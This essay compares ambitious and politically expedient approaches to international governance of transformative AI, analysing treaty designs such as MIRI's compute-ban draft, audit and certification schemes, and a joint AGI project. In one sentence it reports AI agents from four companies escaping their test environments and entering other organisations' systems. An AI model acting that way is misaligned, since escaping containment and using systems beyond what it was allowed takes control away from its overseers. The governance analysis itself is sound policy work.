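# Policy ambition versus political expediency in governing transformative technology

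## The dispute in outline

Policy ambition and political expediency are rival answers to a question about governing powerful technologies: when a technology may remake the world, should policy aim at what the problem needs or at what governments will accept? People who favour ambition want institutions as strong as the technology, such as a binding treaty, an inspectorate with a right of entry, or a single project that the leading states run jointly. People who favour expediency reply that states will refuse such institutions, and that a modest agreement which exists does more good than a strong one which does not. ("Expediency" is often a term of abuse. Here it only means choosing a policy because governments can agree on it now, even if it falls short of the problem.)

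The question is older than AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. AI is the main case today. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Leicht and Singer (2026), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Beijing had rejected the idea and President Trump was not interested in it.

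### The technology

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change economic and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The comparison comes from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 wrote of future AI that would bring a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared his definition with three later ones and fairly criticized all four as ambiguous. They then plotted the world's average output and average capacity for making war over some four thousand years, and found that both began to rise sharply at the industrial revolution. Neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine had so large an effect on its own. Nuclear weapons are an odd case because they transformed war and diplomacy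 but had few economic uses. That AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did is a forecast, and people who reject it have little reason to enter the dispute.

According to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, the large cases are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo the change afterwards, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Trying to abolish electricity today, for example, would very likely kill a great many people. Some choices therefore have a deadline, because an institution may be set up too late to prevent the change.

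Superintelligence means AI, still hypothetical, that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. An executive order of 29 September 2026 gave the term a second meaning in Washington by telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order takes its definition from an existing statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would seem to include a program that recommends films. A campaigner who calls for a ban on superintelligence and an American official who praises super intelligence are therefore probably talking about different things.

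A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. It interests would-be regulators because it is the most physical part of the AI industry. A trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, whereas chips come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Chatham House, the London policy institute, names Nvidia and TSMC as the makers of the chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the suppliers of the infrastructure. It also cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that one future training run could require $100 billion in capital. Inspectors could count chips, although smugglers do move some past export controls.

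The case for international institutions arises because the effects cross borders. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observed that a handful of countries develop the advanced systems and chips, while access to many models is hard to confine within borders. A country can therefore be harmed by a model it did not help build and cannot regulate. Rivalry makes the problem worse. After AI agents from four companies had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* described a collective action problem in which each company fears that restraint will give its competitors the advantage, and each government fears the same of its rivals. A national law can solve the problem between companies but not the one between governments. Three OpenAI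 founders followed similar reasoning in 2023 when they proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee work on superintelligence.

### The argument from expediency

1. A strong international institution needs the consent of the leading states.
2. Those states gain by refusing it.
3. One spoiler state, meaning a state whose refusal, cheating or withdrawal could by itself defeat an agreement's purpose, is enough to undo the work of the rest.
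4. Effort is scarce, so advocates and diplomats should spend it on what can pass.

Few people dispute that international agreements on AI need American consent. Most frontier models come from the United States, which also controls much of the supply of compute. Leicht concludes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that most agreements without American consent would be a farce.

The claim that the leading states gain by refusing is more contestable, though recent evidence tends to support it. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to constrain AI companies by treaty because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them at home if it chooses. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes the American lead partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". The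 Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown would cap China's progress just as its models catch up and its power supply outgrows America's. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, could also require both countries to give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

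This evidence establishes that the present leaders believe they gain. That belief is false if superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents think. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this reply, arguing that states that understood the threat would be desperate to sign a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for their own lives. The reply depends on states understanding the threat, and at present that condition seems not to hold. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat and worry more that it could help a mass movement to topple the Communist Party.

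How much damage a spoiler does depends on what the agreement is for. Leicht said that if one major developer defected from a slowdown among companies, almost as much risk would remain as before. The same reasoning applies to states if the aim is to keep a dangerous system from existing anywhere. An agreement to report accidents would still be useful with a member missing, though less so. The risk of a spoiler is therefore a stronger objection to prohibitions, which the ambitious side tends to want. Members might also cheat in secret. In Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says that Washington could not verify whether China kept its word.

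Leicht therefore advises researchers to largely stop designing comprehensive institutions in advance and instead write narrow, modular proposals that ministers can use when a crisis comes. The Indian Express similarly calls incident management and crisis communication the most feasible area for American and Chinese cooperation. Even feasible cooperation can be slow. The two governments discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

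### The argument from ambition

1. Without management, the harm from the technology may be very large or irreversible.
2. Weak measures do not remove that harm.
3. Political feasibility, meaning how likely a proposal is to win adoption and last if capable actors seriously try, changes with events and with effort.
4. So people should prepare strong designs, and seek them, now.

The starkest version of the first premise is that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens with that claim but does not depend on it. The proposal also considers how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%.

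Specialists in international security disagree about where the harm lies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI that would match people across a general range of valuable tasks. Miles Brundage thinks the race towards such AI makes developers cut corners on safety, which may lead to catastrophe. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the uncertain period before it arrives, when rivals can misjudge each other, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. James Fearon doubts that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence, and fears instead that it would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. All three views are consistent with the premise that the harm *may* be very large, but that premise is too weak to determine how strong an institution the risk would justify.

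Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* states the objection to weak measures most bluntly, calling an international prohibition "the only solution". An emergency line between Washington and Beijing, for example, might stop an accident from growing into a war, but it would not stop anyone from building the system that had the accident. Supporters of such lines can accept this, because they claim only that partial measures reduce the danger. The objection holds only if the risk left after every attainable partial measure would be intolerable, a much stronger claim that its defenders need to support in some detail.

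The claim that feasibility changes has good support, some of it from the other camp. Leicht opens his essay with the naval arms race that continued for four years after the First World War. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible when Britain could no longer afford the race and America had little need of more ships. Singer, his co-author at Carnegie, thinks China's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects current geopolitics and may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Elections also affect what is feasible. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the American midterms of November 2026, Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He expects the range of measures with majorities in both parties to keep growing, but he also expects a presidential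 veto to block strong legislation for now.

Changes in opinion can also hurt the ambitious side. Leicht points out that each time a government takes fresh notice of AI, it revises what it wants, so an early treaty negotiated around one set of worries may fail when another set replaces them. His example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and nearly failed once heads of government decided that AI was an economic and strategic matter.

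The conclusion conflates preparing a strong design with seeking one, which requires very different resources. A few researchers can prepare a design, given some patience. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist and aims to give direction to research and policy. Seeking a strong design takes ministers' time and political capital, the scarce resources that worry the expedient side. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also wants governments to seek a strong design, and to do so before another warning shot.

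### Where the two sides part

The two lists are mostly compatible. A reader could accept that Washington and Beijing gain by refusing today and that a single holdout would wreck a ban, but also that the harm may be irreversible and that feasibility may change. That reader would still have to choose between the strong design and the modest one. The choice depends on how fast feasibility changes compared with the technology, and on whether a campaign for the strong design helps or crowds out the modest one. It also depends on whether an institution strong enough to control the technology would be safe to have, a question missing from both lists.

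Most of the premises are matters of fact or forecast, however poor the evidence. They concern whether states gain by refusing, whether one spoiler defeats the rest, how large the harm may be, how much of it weak measures leave in place, and how readily feasibility shifts. Diplomatic history cannot settle how much present benefit to give up for a lower chance of permanent loss, or whose loss counts, because those are questions of value. The two conclusions, to spend effort on what can pass and to seek strong designs now, are claims about strategy, and each depends on both the facts and the values.

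The ambitious side consists mainly of AI safety researchers and campaigners, with a few legislators such as Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to ban artificial superintelligence. The expedient side consists largely of foreign-policy analysts who would like more international control than they expect to get. President Trump does not belong with them, because he does not want a strong international institution. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". His refusal is evidence that consent to such an institution is hard to get.

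Many people hold a mixed view. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper predicted many overlapping bodies, some with universal membership and some with a few like-minded states, and suggested that non-binding principles might become law over time. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would be narrow in membership and subject matter but would enforce its standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Wiblin favours tighter controls on chip exports to China partly because he thinks they would strengthen America's bargaining position if it ever wanted a treaty. He may be right, but Beijing already accuses Washington of using such restrictions to suppress Chinese companies, and a partial measure that confirms the suspicion could make the treaty harder to reach.

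## What makes a governance design ambitious

Policy ambition is how far a proposal would move states from what they would do anyway. It is more useful to measure depth, breadth and authority separately than to place proposals on a single scale from timid to bold, as people often do. Depth is how much a state would have to change its conduct compared with having no agreement. Breadth is how many states and activities the agreement covers. Authority concerns who inspects, who decides whether a state has broken the rules, and who punishes it if it has.

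A promise by every government to develop AI responsibly would be extremely broad, but it would have very little depth and no authority. A deal in which the United States and China each closed one laboratory while the other's officials watched would change much more, despite being narrow.

### Depth and compliance

The idea of depth comes from an argument about whether treaties need punishments. By the 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists had noticed that states keep most of the treaties they sign, even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, thought that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change, so consultation and technical help would work better than sanctions. If they were right, people who want a strong AI treaty could worry much less about who would punish the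 United States or China for breaking it.

In the best-known reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but rejected the inference drawn from it. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States similarly choose what they agree to, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements that they expect someone to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that most treaties require little.

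Depth measures how much an agreement requires its parties to change. The depth of a pollution treaty, for example, is the gap between the pollution it permits and the pollution there would have been without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so researchers estimate it from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend. Downs and colleagues admit that both estimates are crude. They are even cruder for AI because the trend is so steep. A cap that held training runs at today's largest size would require no change compared with the situation at signing, but a drastic change compared with the trend.

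Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Without a treaty, two states would each set a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their numerical example, punishing cheating with two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

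Those figures depend on assumed payoffs and a 5% interest rate, so they don't apply directly to AI. The claim that deeper agreements need heavier punishments *when states gain by cheating* does carry over. Because of that condition, people who expect governments to come to fear superintelligence for their own sakes can accept the model and still hope for a deep ban with little enforcement.

The historical evidence suggests that some treaties required little beyond what states would have done anyway. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, signed in 1972, froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the numbers already built or under construction. Its successor would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. But the arms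 treaties at the end of the Cold War made large cuts with little provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues answer that those treaties may have been shallower than they look, because the Soviet system, whose behaviour supplies the baseline, was disappearing. That is plausible, but it also shows how easily a critic can make a treaty seem shallow by assuming something different about what would have happened without it.

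The most instructive case is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry, yet compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was hardly less demanding than the old one, but port officials could enforce it by checking certificates and detaining any ship without one, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

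### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is among the most detailed of the ambitious designs. It has fifteen draft articles with commentary and describes most of its numbers as best guesses.

The central rule would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them for anyone to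 download.

These limits are stricter than a freeze. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a new run of that size would be illegal. Companies could keep running their existing models, which is meant to preserve most of AI's present benefits.

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must know where the chips are. The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into facilities open to inspection. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Sixteen such chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could thus train a modest model quickly but would need years to break the ban. Officials would also track new chips from the factory onwards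 and normally bar members from selling them to non-members. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

The limits on research are probably the most controversial part, and the drafters include them reluctantly. They do so because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with sixteen chips could then secretly train it in a week. The draft would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across scattered machines, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach research that the treaty's technical body had prohibited, though work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. American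 and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. The drafters think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

The United States and China must both join the treaty, and would initially make up the Executive Council that governs it. The aim is for every other country to follow, encouraged by access to chips and, if necessary, pressured by sanctions. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign alongside China. The suggested solution is an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan already accepts without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

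A violator would first face extra monitoring, an order to give up hardware, or sanctions. If those failed, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could use the same measures against countries that never joined. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A state would most likely be leaving in order to use that hardware, and this condition would prevent it from doing so.

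This authority has a gap. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, requires consensus in the Executive Council. Read literally, this lets China and the United States each veto inspections of their own sites. A formal finding that either had broken the treaty seems to require the same consensus. The gap is narrowed by the constant presence of inspectors at declared facilities and by both countries' use of their intelligence agencies. Members could also take protective actions on their own judgement, with the Council reviewing them afterwards. Still, enforcement against the two countries that matter most would ultimately depend on what each dared to do to the other. This is also true without a treaty, but the treaty would give both of them much better information.

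Besides the lack of political will, the drafters concede that the treaty would give up America's lead, forgo some useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets. They also concede that governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers, although they think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater danger to freedom. They say that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, while the legal limit is 16. A few researchers with ordinary computers might also discover a method that needs far less computation, which would undermine the scheme.

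The draft mainly restricts the training of new models because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much by themselves. If they can, inspectors must also monitor what existing models are doing, and the drafters do not know how hard that would be. The assumption about existing models is now more than a year old and is probably the most outdated part of the draft.

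### Audits, certificates and joint ownership

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require rigorous oversight for training models above a compute threshold, rather than starting with a ban. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and its internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

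The threshold determines how many developers such a treaty would reach. The earlier proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Membership is also a problem, because the safety institutes or similar bodies they list are in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China. A network of those institutes alone would have no inspectors in America's main competitor. A developer that failed an audit would have to pause, but it is hard to see what would make it obey if its own government supported it.

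How demanding the treaty would be depends largely on the clause that assigns the burden of proof. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe, so if developers had to prove safety, few powerful models could pass, and the conditional treaty would come close to MIRI's halt. Most models would probably pass if auditors had to prove danger instead. The researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review disagree on this point. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing proof of danger before they intervene, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

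An older proposal would have an international body regulate governments and leave governments to regulate companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written in the months before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, proposed an International AI Organization to certify that each country's regulators met common standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A country that violated the standards would lose its certificate and its access to members' AI markets. The proposal borrows from several existing bodies, including the IMO, whose success with tankers also depended on keeping offenders out of places where they wanted to do business.

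The cleverest part of the plan addresses members' temptation to keep trading with offenders. A country could lose its certificate if its laws did not include the trade penalties, so states would have to cooperate to spare an offender, rather than to punish one as they normally do. Trager and colleagues were willing to begin with a small group, so no particular country would have to join at the start, but trade penalties from a small group would be a weak deterrent.

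The plan also left the depth of the agreement undecided. Governments were to settle the organization's structure within six months of a summit and work out the standards separately. Strict standards would make this a deep agreement, while weak ones would produce a certificate that everyone already qualified for. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict what governments build for their militaries. That made agreement easier to imagine in 2023, when the main worry was private companies, but it leaves out much of the rivalry between states.

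Under the last design, governments would build the technology together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases this design on Intelsat, an international organization that states founded to establish and own a global satellite communications system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Earlier writers had often compared a joint AGI project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but Forethought expects AGI to have mainly commercial uses. It regards Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build something of commercial and strategic importance. Unlike with AGI, however, nobody feared that a communications satellite might escape its owners' control.

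Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a concrete design, which it describes as a work in progress. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany included for their place in the chip supply chain. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and, eventually, superintelligence, using training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would happen otherwise.

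Only the United States has to join the project. It would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade with members.

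Forethought also considers what would happen if the United States broke the agreement. Leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted model. These measures are more practical against a powerful violator than a council vote it could block. However, half of the data centres would be on American soil, and it is unclear how long a foreign-controlled switch would keep working once American officials decided to remove it.

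### Comparing the designs

For contrast, the table also includes the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency.

| Design | Depth | Breadth | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Very high: stops frontier training and much research | Aims at all states; covers chips, training and research | Strong over most states, weaker over the US and China |
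| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Moderate to high, depending on the burden of proof | Developers above a compute threshold | Safety institutes can order a pause |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Undecided until members set standards | Open to all states; civilian AI only | National regulators, backed by loss of trade |
| Joint project (Forethought) | High for who may build AGI | Nine founders, then others; frontier training | Weighted votes, shutdown switches and loss of trade |
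| UNESCO recommendation | Low | Nearly all states; many uses of AI | Almost none |

The entries in a row of the table cannot sensibly be added into a single score. If only the United States and China adopted MIRI's limits on training, the agreement would cover two countries, compared with nearly two hundred for UNESCO's recommendation, but it would still change far more of what AI companies do. The MIRI draft roughly estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, while a halt by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. A two-year delay would not be a solution, but it is longer than a recommendation on ethics is likely to produce.

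Depth also varies between the members of a single agreement. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would require the United States to give up a great deal and Paraguay almost nothing. Countries with nothing to give up can therefore sign a treaty quickly. Their signatures have some value, since a company might otherwise move its chips to a country outside the treaty, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much the treaty has changed so far.

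Downs and colleagues suspected, but did not claim to know, that greater depth often means less breadth. A small group can set stricter rules for itself by leaving out the states that would most often need to break them. This trade-off would be unfortunate for AI, because the states most tempted to break the rules include those whose absence would do the most harm.

A deep agreement is not necessarily a good one either. Downs and colleagues first define depth as the share of the possible benefits of cooperation that an agreement captures, then use the change in states' behaviour as a more practical measure. These measures can give very different results. Forethought accepts that its joint project would speed up AI development, but thinks that gaining more control over the process is worth it. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is itself a mistake would agree that the project changes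 a great deal, but would still oppose it.

### Grand, large, binding and utopian

A grand design scores high on all three measures and would settle the main problem with one institution or treaty. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was a grand design for nuclear energy, and the MIRI draft is one for AI, even with the gap in its inspections. The certification scheme is not a grand design, at least until somebody writes the standards and finds a way to deal with militaries.

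Critics of grand designs often confuse ambition with similar-sounding ideas, such as size. An institution can have a lot of money, staff or members and still do very little to change what states do. The joint AGI project would be large, since Forethought expects the biggest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. But an inspectorate with a few hundred staff and the power to enter and shut down any data centre could be much more ambitious than a conference of every government.

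A binding agreement isn't necessarily ambitious, because "binding" describes only its legal form. The 1972 missile agreement bound both superpowers but let them keep roughly the launchers they had. Conversely, two governments could stop their largest training runs through parallel announcements, without a treaty. That would be a deep change with no legal obligation, and either government could reverse it the next day.

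Calling a design "utopian" is a different kind of charge, a prediction that states could never adopt it or keep to it. States have adopted some ambitious agreements. According to Downs and colleagues, specialists consider the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, and it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They had more trouble complying with it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to the ones they knew about.

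## What political feasibility means, and when it is a reason to ask for less

People who call a treaty infeasible may mean that nobody could bring it about, or that the people who could don't want to. If nobody could, the treaty is ruled out. Unwillingness only makes it harder to achieve, by a little or a lot, and may change after an election or an accident.

### The chance of success, given a serious attempt

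In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed two tests that distinguish these complaints. Their categorical test rules out an option only if a hard constraint, such as a contradiction or a law of nature, prevents it. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012) adds temporary limits, such as the most money a builder could raise by any means for a project. A treaty that required governments to recover every copy of a model the public has already downloaded would fail this test. A treaty that closed the largest data centres would pass, because governments can close buildings. Most proposals in the AI debate pass, so the test is little help in choosing among them.

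The comparative test ranks options by how probable success would be if the agent concerned tried. Success becomes less probable, without becoming impossible, because of soft constraints, which include the economic system, entrenched institutions, culture and the motives of other people. Lawford-Smith writes the idea as

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

where SF(O) is the degree of feasibility of an outcome O, and max A is whichever action open to the agent gives O its best chance. Using the best action is a way of being fair to the proposal. Somebody who wants to know how easily a window breaks should imagine throwing a brick at it, not staring at it. For the same reason, a conference speech that nobody followed up is poor evidence that an AI treaty is infeasible.

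Feasibility also depends on whether a policy would last. Leicht describes how the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme collapsed even though China and Russia had joined the American-led effort and Iran had mostly complied. A treaty that states would sign but soon abandon is less feasible than their willingness to sign suggests.

Lawford-Smith includes the condition that the agent tries so that people who refuse to act are not excused as if they were unable to. An agent's own reluctance therefore does not count against feasibility, but everybody else's does, so the same reform can be easy for one agent and hard for another. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) gives an example from American healthcare. A senator can make a reform more likely to pass by voting for it, whereas a campaigner needs a great deal of time and money to change the senator's mind.

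An American president could likewise open talks on an AI treaty with a phone call. For a campaigner, the president's dislike of treaties is a severe but soft constraint, and "Washington will never agree" is useful information. When the administration says the same thing, it is making an excuse, because the decision to open talks is its own.

Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has a procedure for making joint decisions, which would include a fruit-pickers' union but not a crowd of strangers. The United States and China could together stop most frontier training, but nobody makes decisions for both. She argues similarly that calling carbon neutrality feasible because every country could do its part would ignore the problem of getting them all to act. So saying that "humanity could simply stop" shows only that stopping is possible.

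Feasibility also changes over time, partly because people learn things. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese today, but she could enrol in a class. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, observes that people in the early twentieth century did not know enough to make space flight feasible, although the laws of physics always allowed it. If doctors cannot eradicate a disease because they have no vaccine, that may be a reason to fund research instead of giving up. Inspecting data centres is a similar case. Leicht accepts that researchers have made real progress on verification technology, but he thinks governments are currently too suspicious to trust it. An inspection method that revealed less about the models it checked would probably make a deep treaty more feasible, even if no government became more worried about AI.

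### Likely, popular and expedient

The likelihood of an agreement depends on both whether anyone tries to reach one and whether the attempt succeeds. Suppose a serious attempt at a treaty would have a 50% chance of success, but there is only a 2% chance that anyone will make one. A forecaster should say that the treaty is about 1% likely. A president deciding whether to make the attempt should use the 50% figure rather than the forecaster's 1%.

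Surveys of experts tend to measure likelihood. In a policy Delphi, researchers question a panel anonymously over several rounds to map its disagreements. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one on European AI governance between April and June 2024 (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. The 22 who answered the first round included academics, policymakers and think-tank staff, but only two people from industry.

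One statement in that round was that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade, through multilateral treaties or international bodies. Of the respondents, 86% called this desirable or very desirable, but only 28% called it likely or very likely. It was rated unlikely or very unlikely by 37%, and the rest were neutral. The average score out of five was 4.38 for desirability and 2.91 for probability. The panel was small, so the 28% amounts to six people.

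Ojanen and colleagues call the difference a "desirability-probability gap", and suspect that talk of an AI race widens it by making the best options look like ways to lose. The panel saw a similar gap for new forms of citizen participation in the EU's AI governance, which it scored 4.14 for desirability and 2.82 for probability. That is slightly more pessimistic than its scores for treaties, even though the EU could introduce such participation without US or Chinese agreement. Some of the pessimism about global treaties may therefore be pessimism about politics in general. The panel also answered before Trump returned to office, and was not asked what would happen if the leading governments made a serious attempt at a treaty.

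Popularity is one soft constraint among many. Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, which helps anyone who wants Congress to act but cannot prevent a veto. Some measures don't need public support. Two ministries can set up an emergency line between them even though few voters have any opinion about it.

Expediency is a way of choosing among options, and feasibility is a property of the options themselves. An expedient negotiator chooses mainly by what is feasible now, while Lawford-Smith weighs feasibility alongside the value of an outcome and the risks of pursuing it. On her view, it can make sense to pursue an outcome with a low chance of success if it would be good enough, but never one with no chance.

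### The case for asking for less

Leicht's case against designing comprehensive institutions before a crisis is almost entirely about soft constraints, which he thinks are severe enough to make such institutions "nearly impossible". He begins with incentives, arguing that because Washington can regulate its own companies at home, it mostly wants other things from foreign governments, such as military bases, intelligence and help with export controls. During the Cold War, Washington was willing to make concessions to get allies to join bodies like Intelsat, but Leicht thinks it now refuses even minor ones for such purposes.

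He does not expect anyone else to fill the gap. A Chinese initiative would make Washington suspicious of every country that joined it, and those countries need American chips and models. The middle powers, which have some influence but no leading AI industry, know and care less about AI than the governments they would like to restrain. The leading AI countries might also see a proposal from them as a ploy to catch up.

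Leicht also argues that governments disagree about how much AI matters. His evidence is an American plan for chip exports that sorted the world into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access. India landed in the second tier, and the European Union's members were split between the first and second. Leicht thinks governments that understood the stakes would have bargained and threatened over their places, and he saw little sign of it. His inference was reasonable at the time, although governments sometimes complain in private. Even if they all agreed tomorrow on AI's importance, a treaty would take years, long enough for another shift in priorities like the one that nearly sank the EU's AI Act.

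He expects any real agreement to come afterwards, in reaction to an event such as the release of an engineered pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to a rogue state, an arms race that had become too expensive, or mass migration after an economic shock. Heads of government would settle the terms at hurried summits with whatever advisers they could find. He therefore wants researchers to prepare narrow proposals in the language of the ministries concerned, and experts to brief countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He acknowledges that hurried diplomacy is risky, citing the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators pushed the experts aside because voters wanted Germany punished.

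Dean Ball, a policy researcher, reaches a similarly modest position by starting with domestic policy. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that joined and met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm its customers did with its models. The private bodies would compete under government supervision, so that different methods of oversight could be tested against each other.

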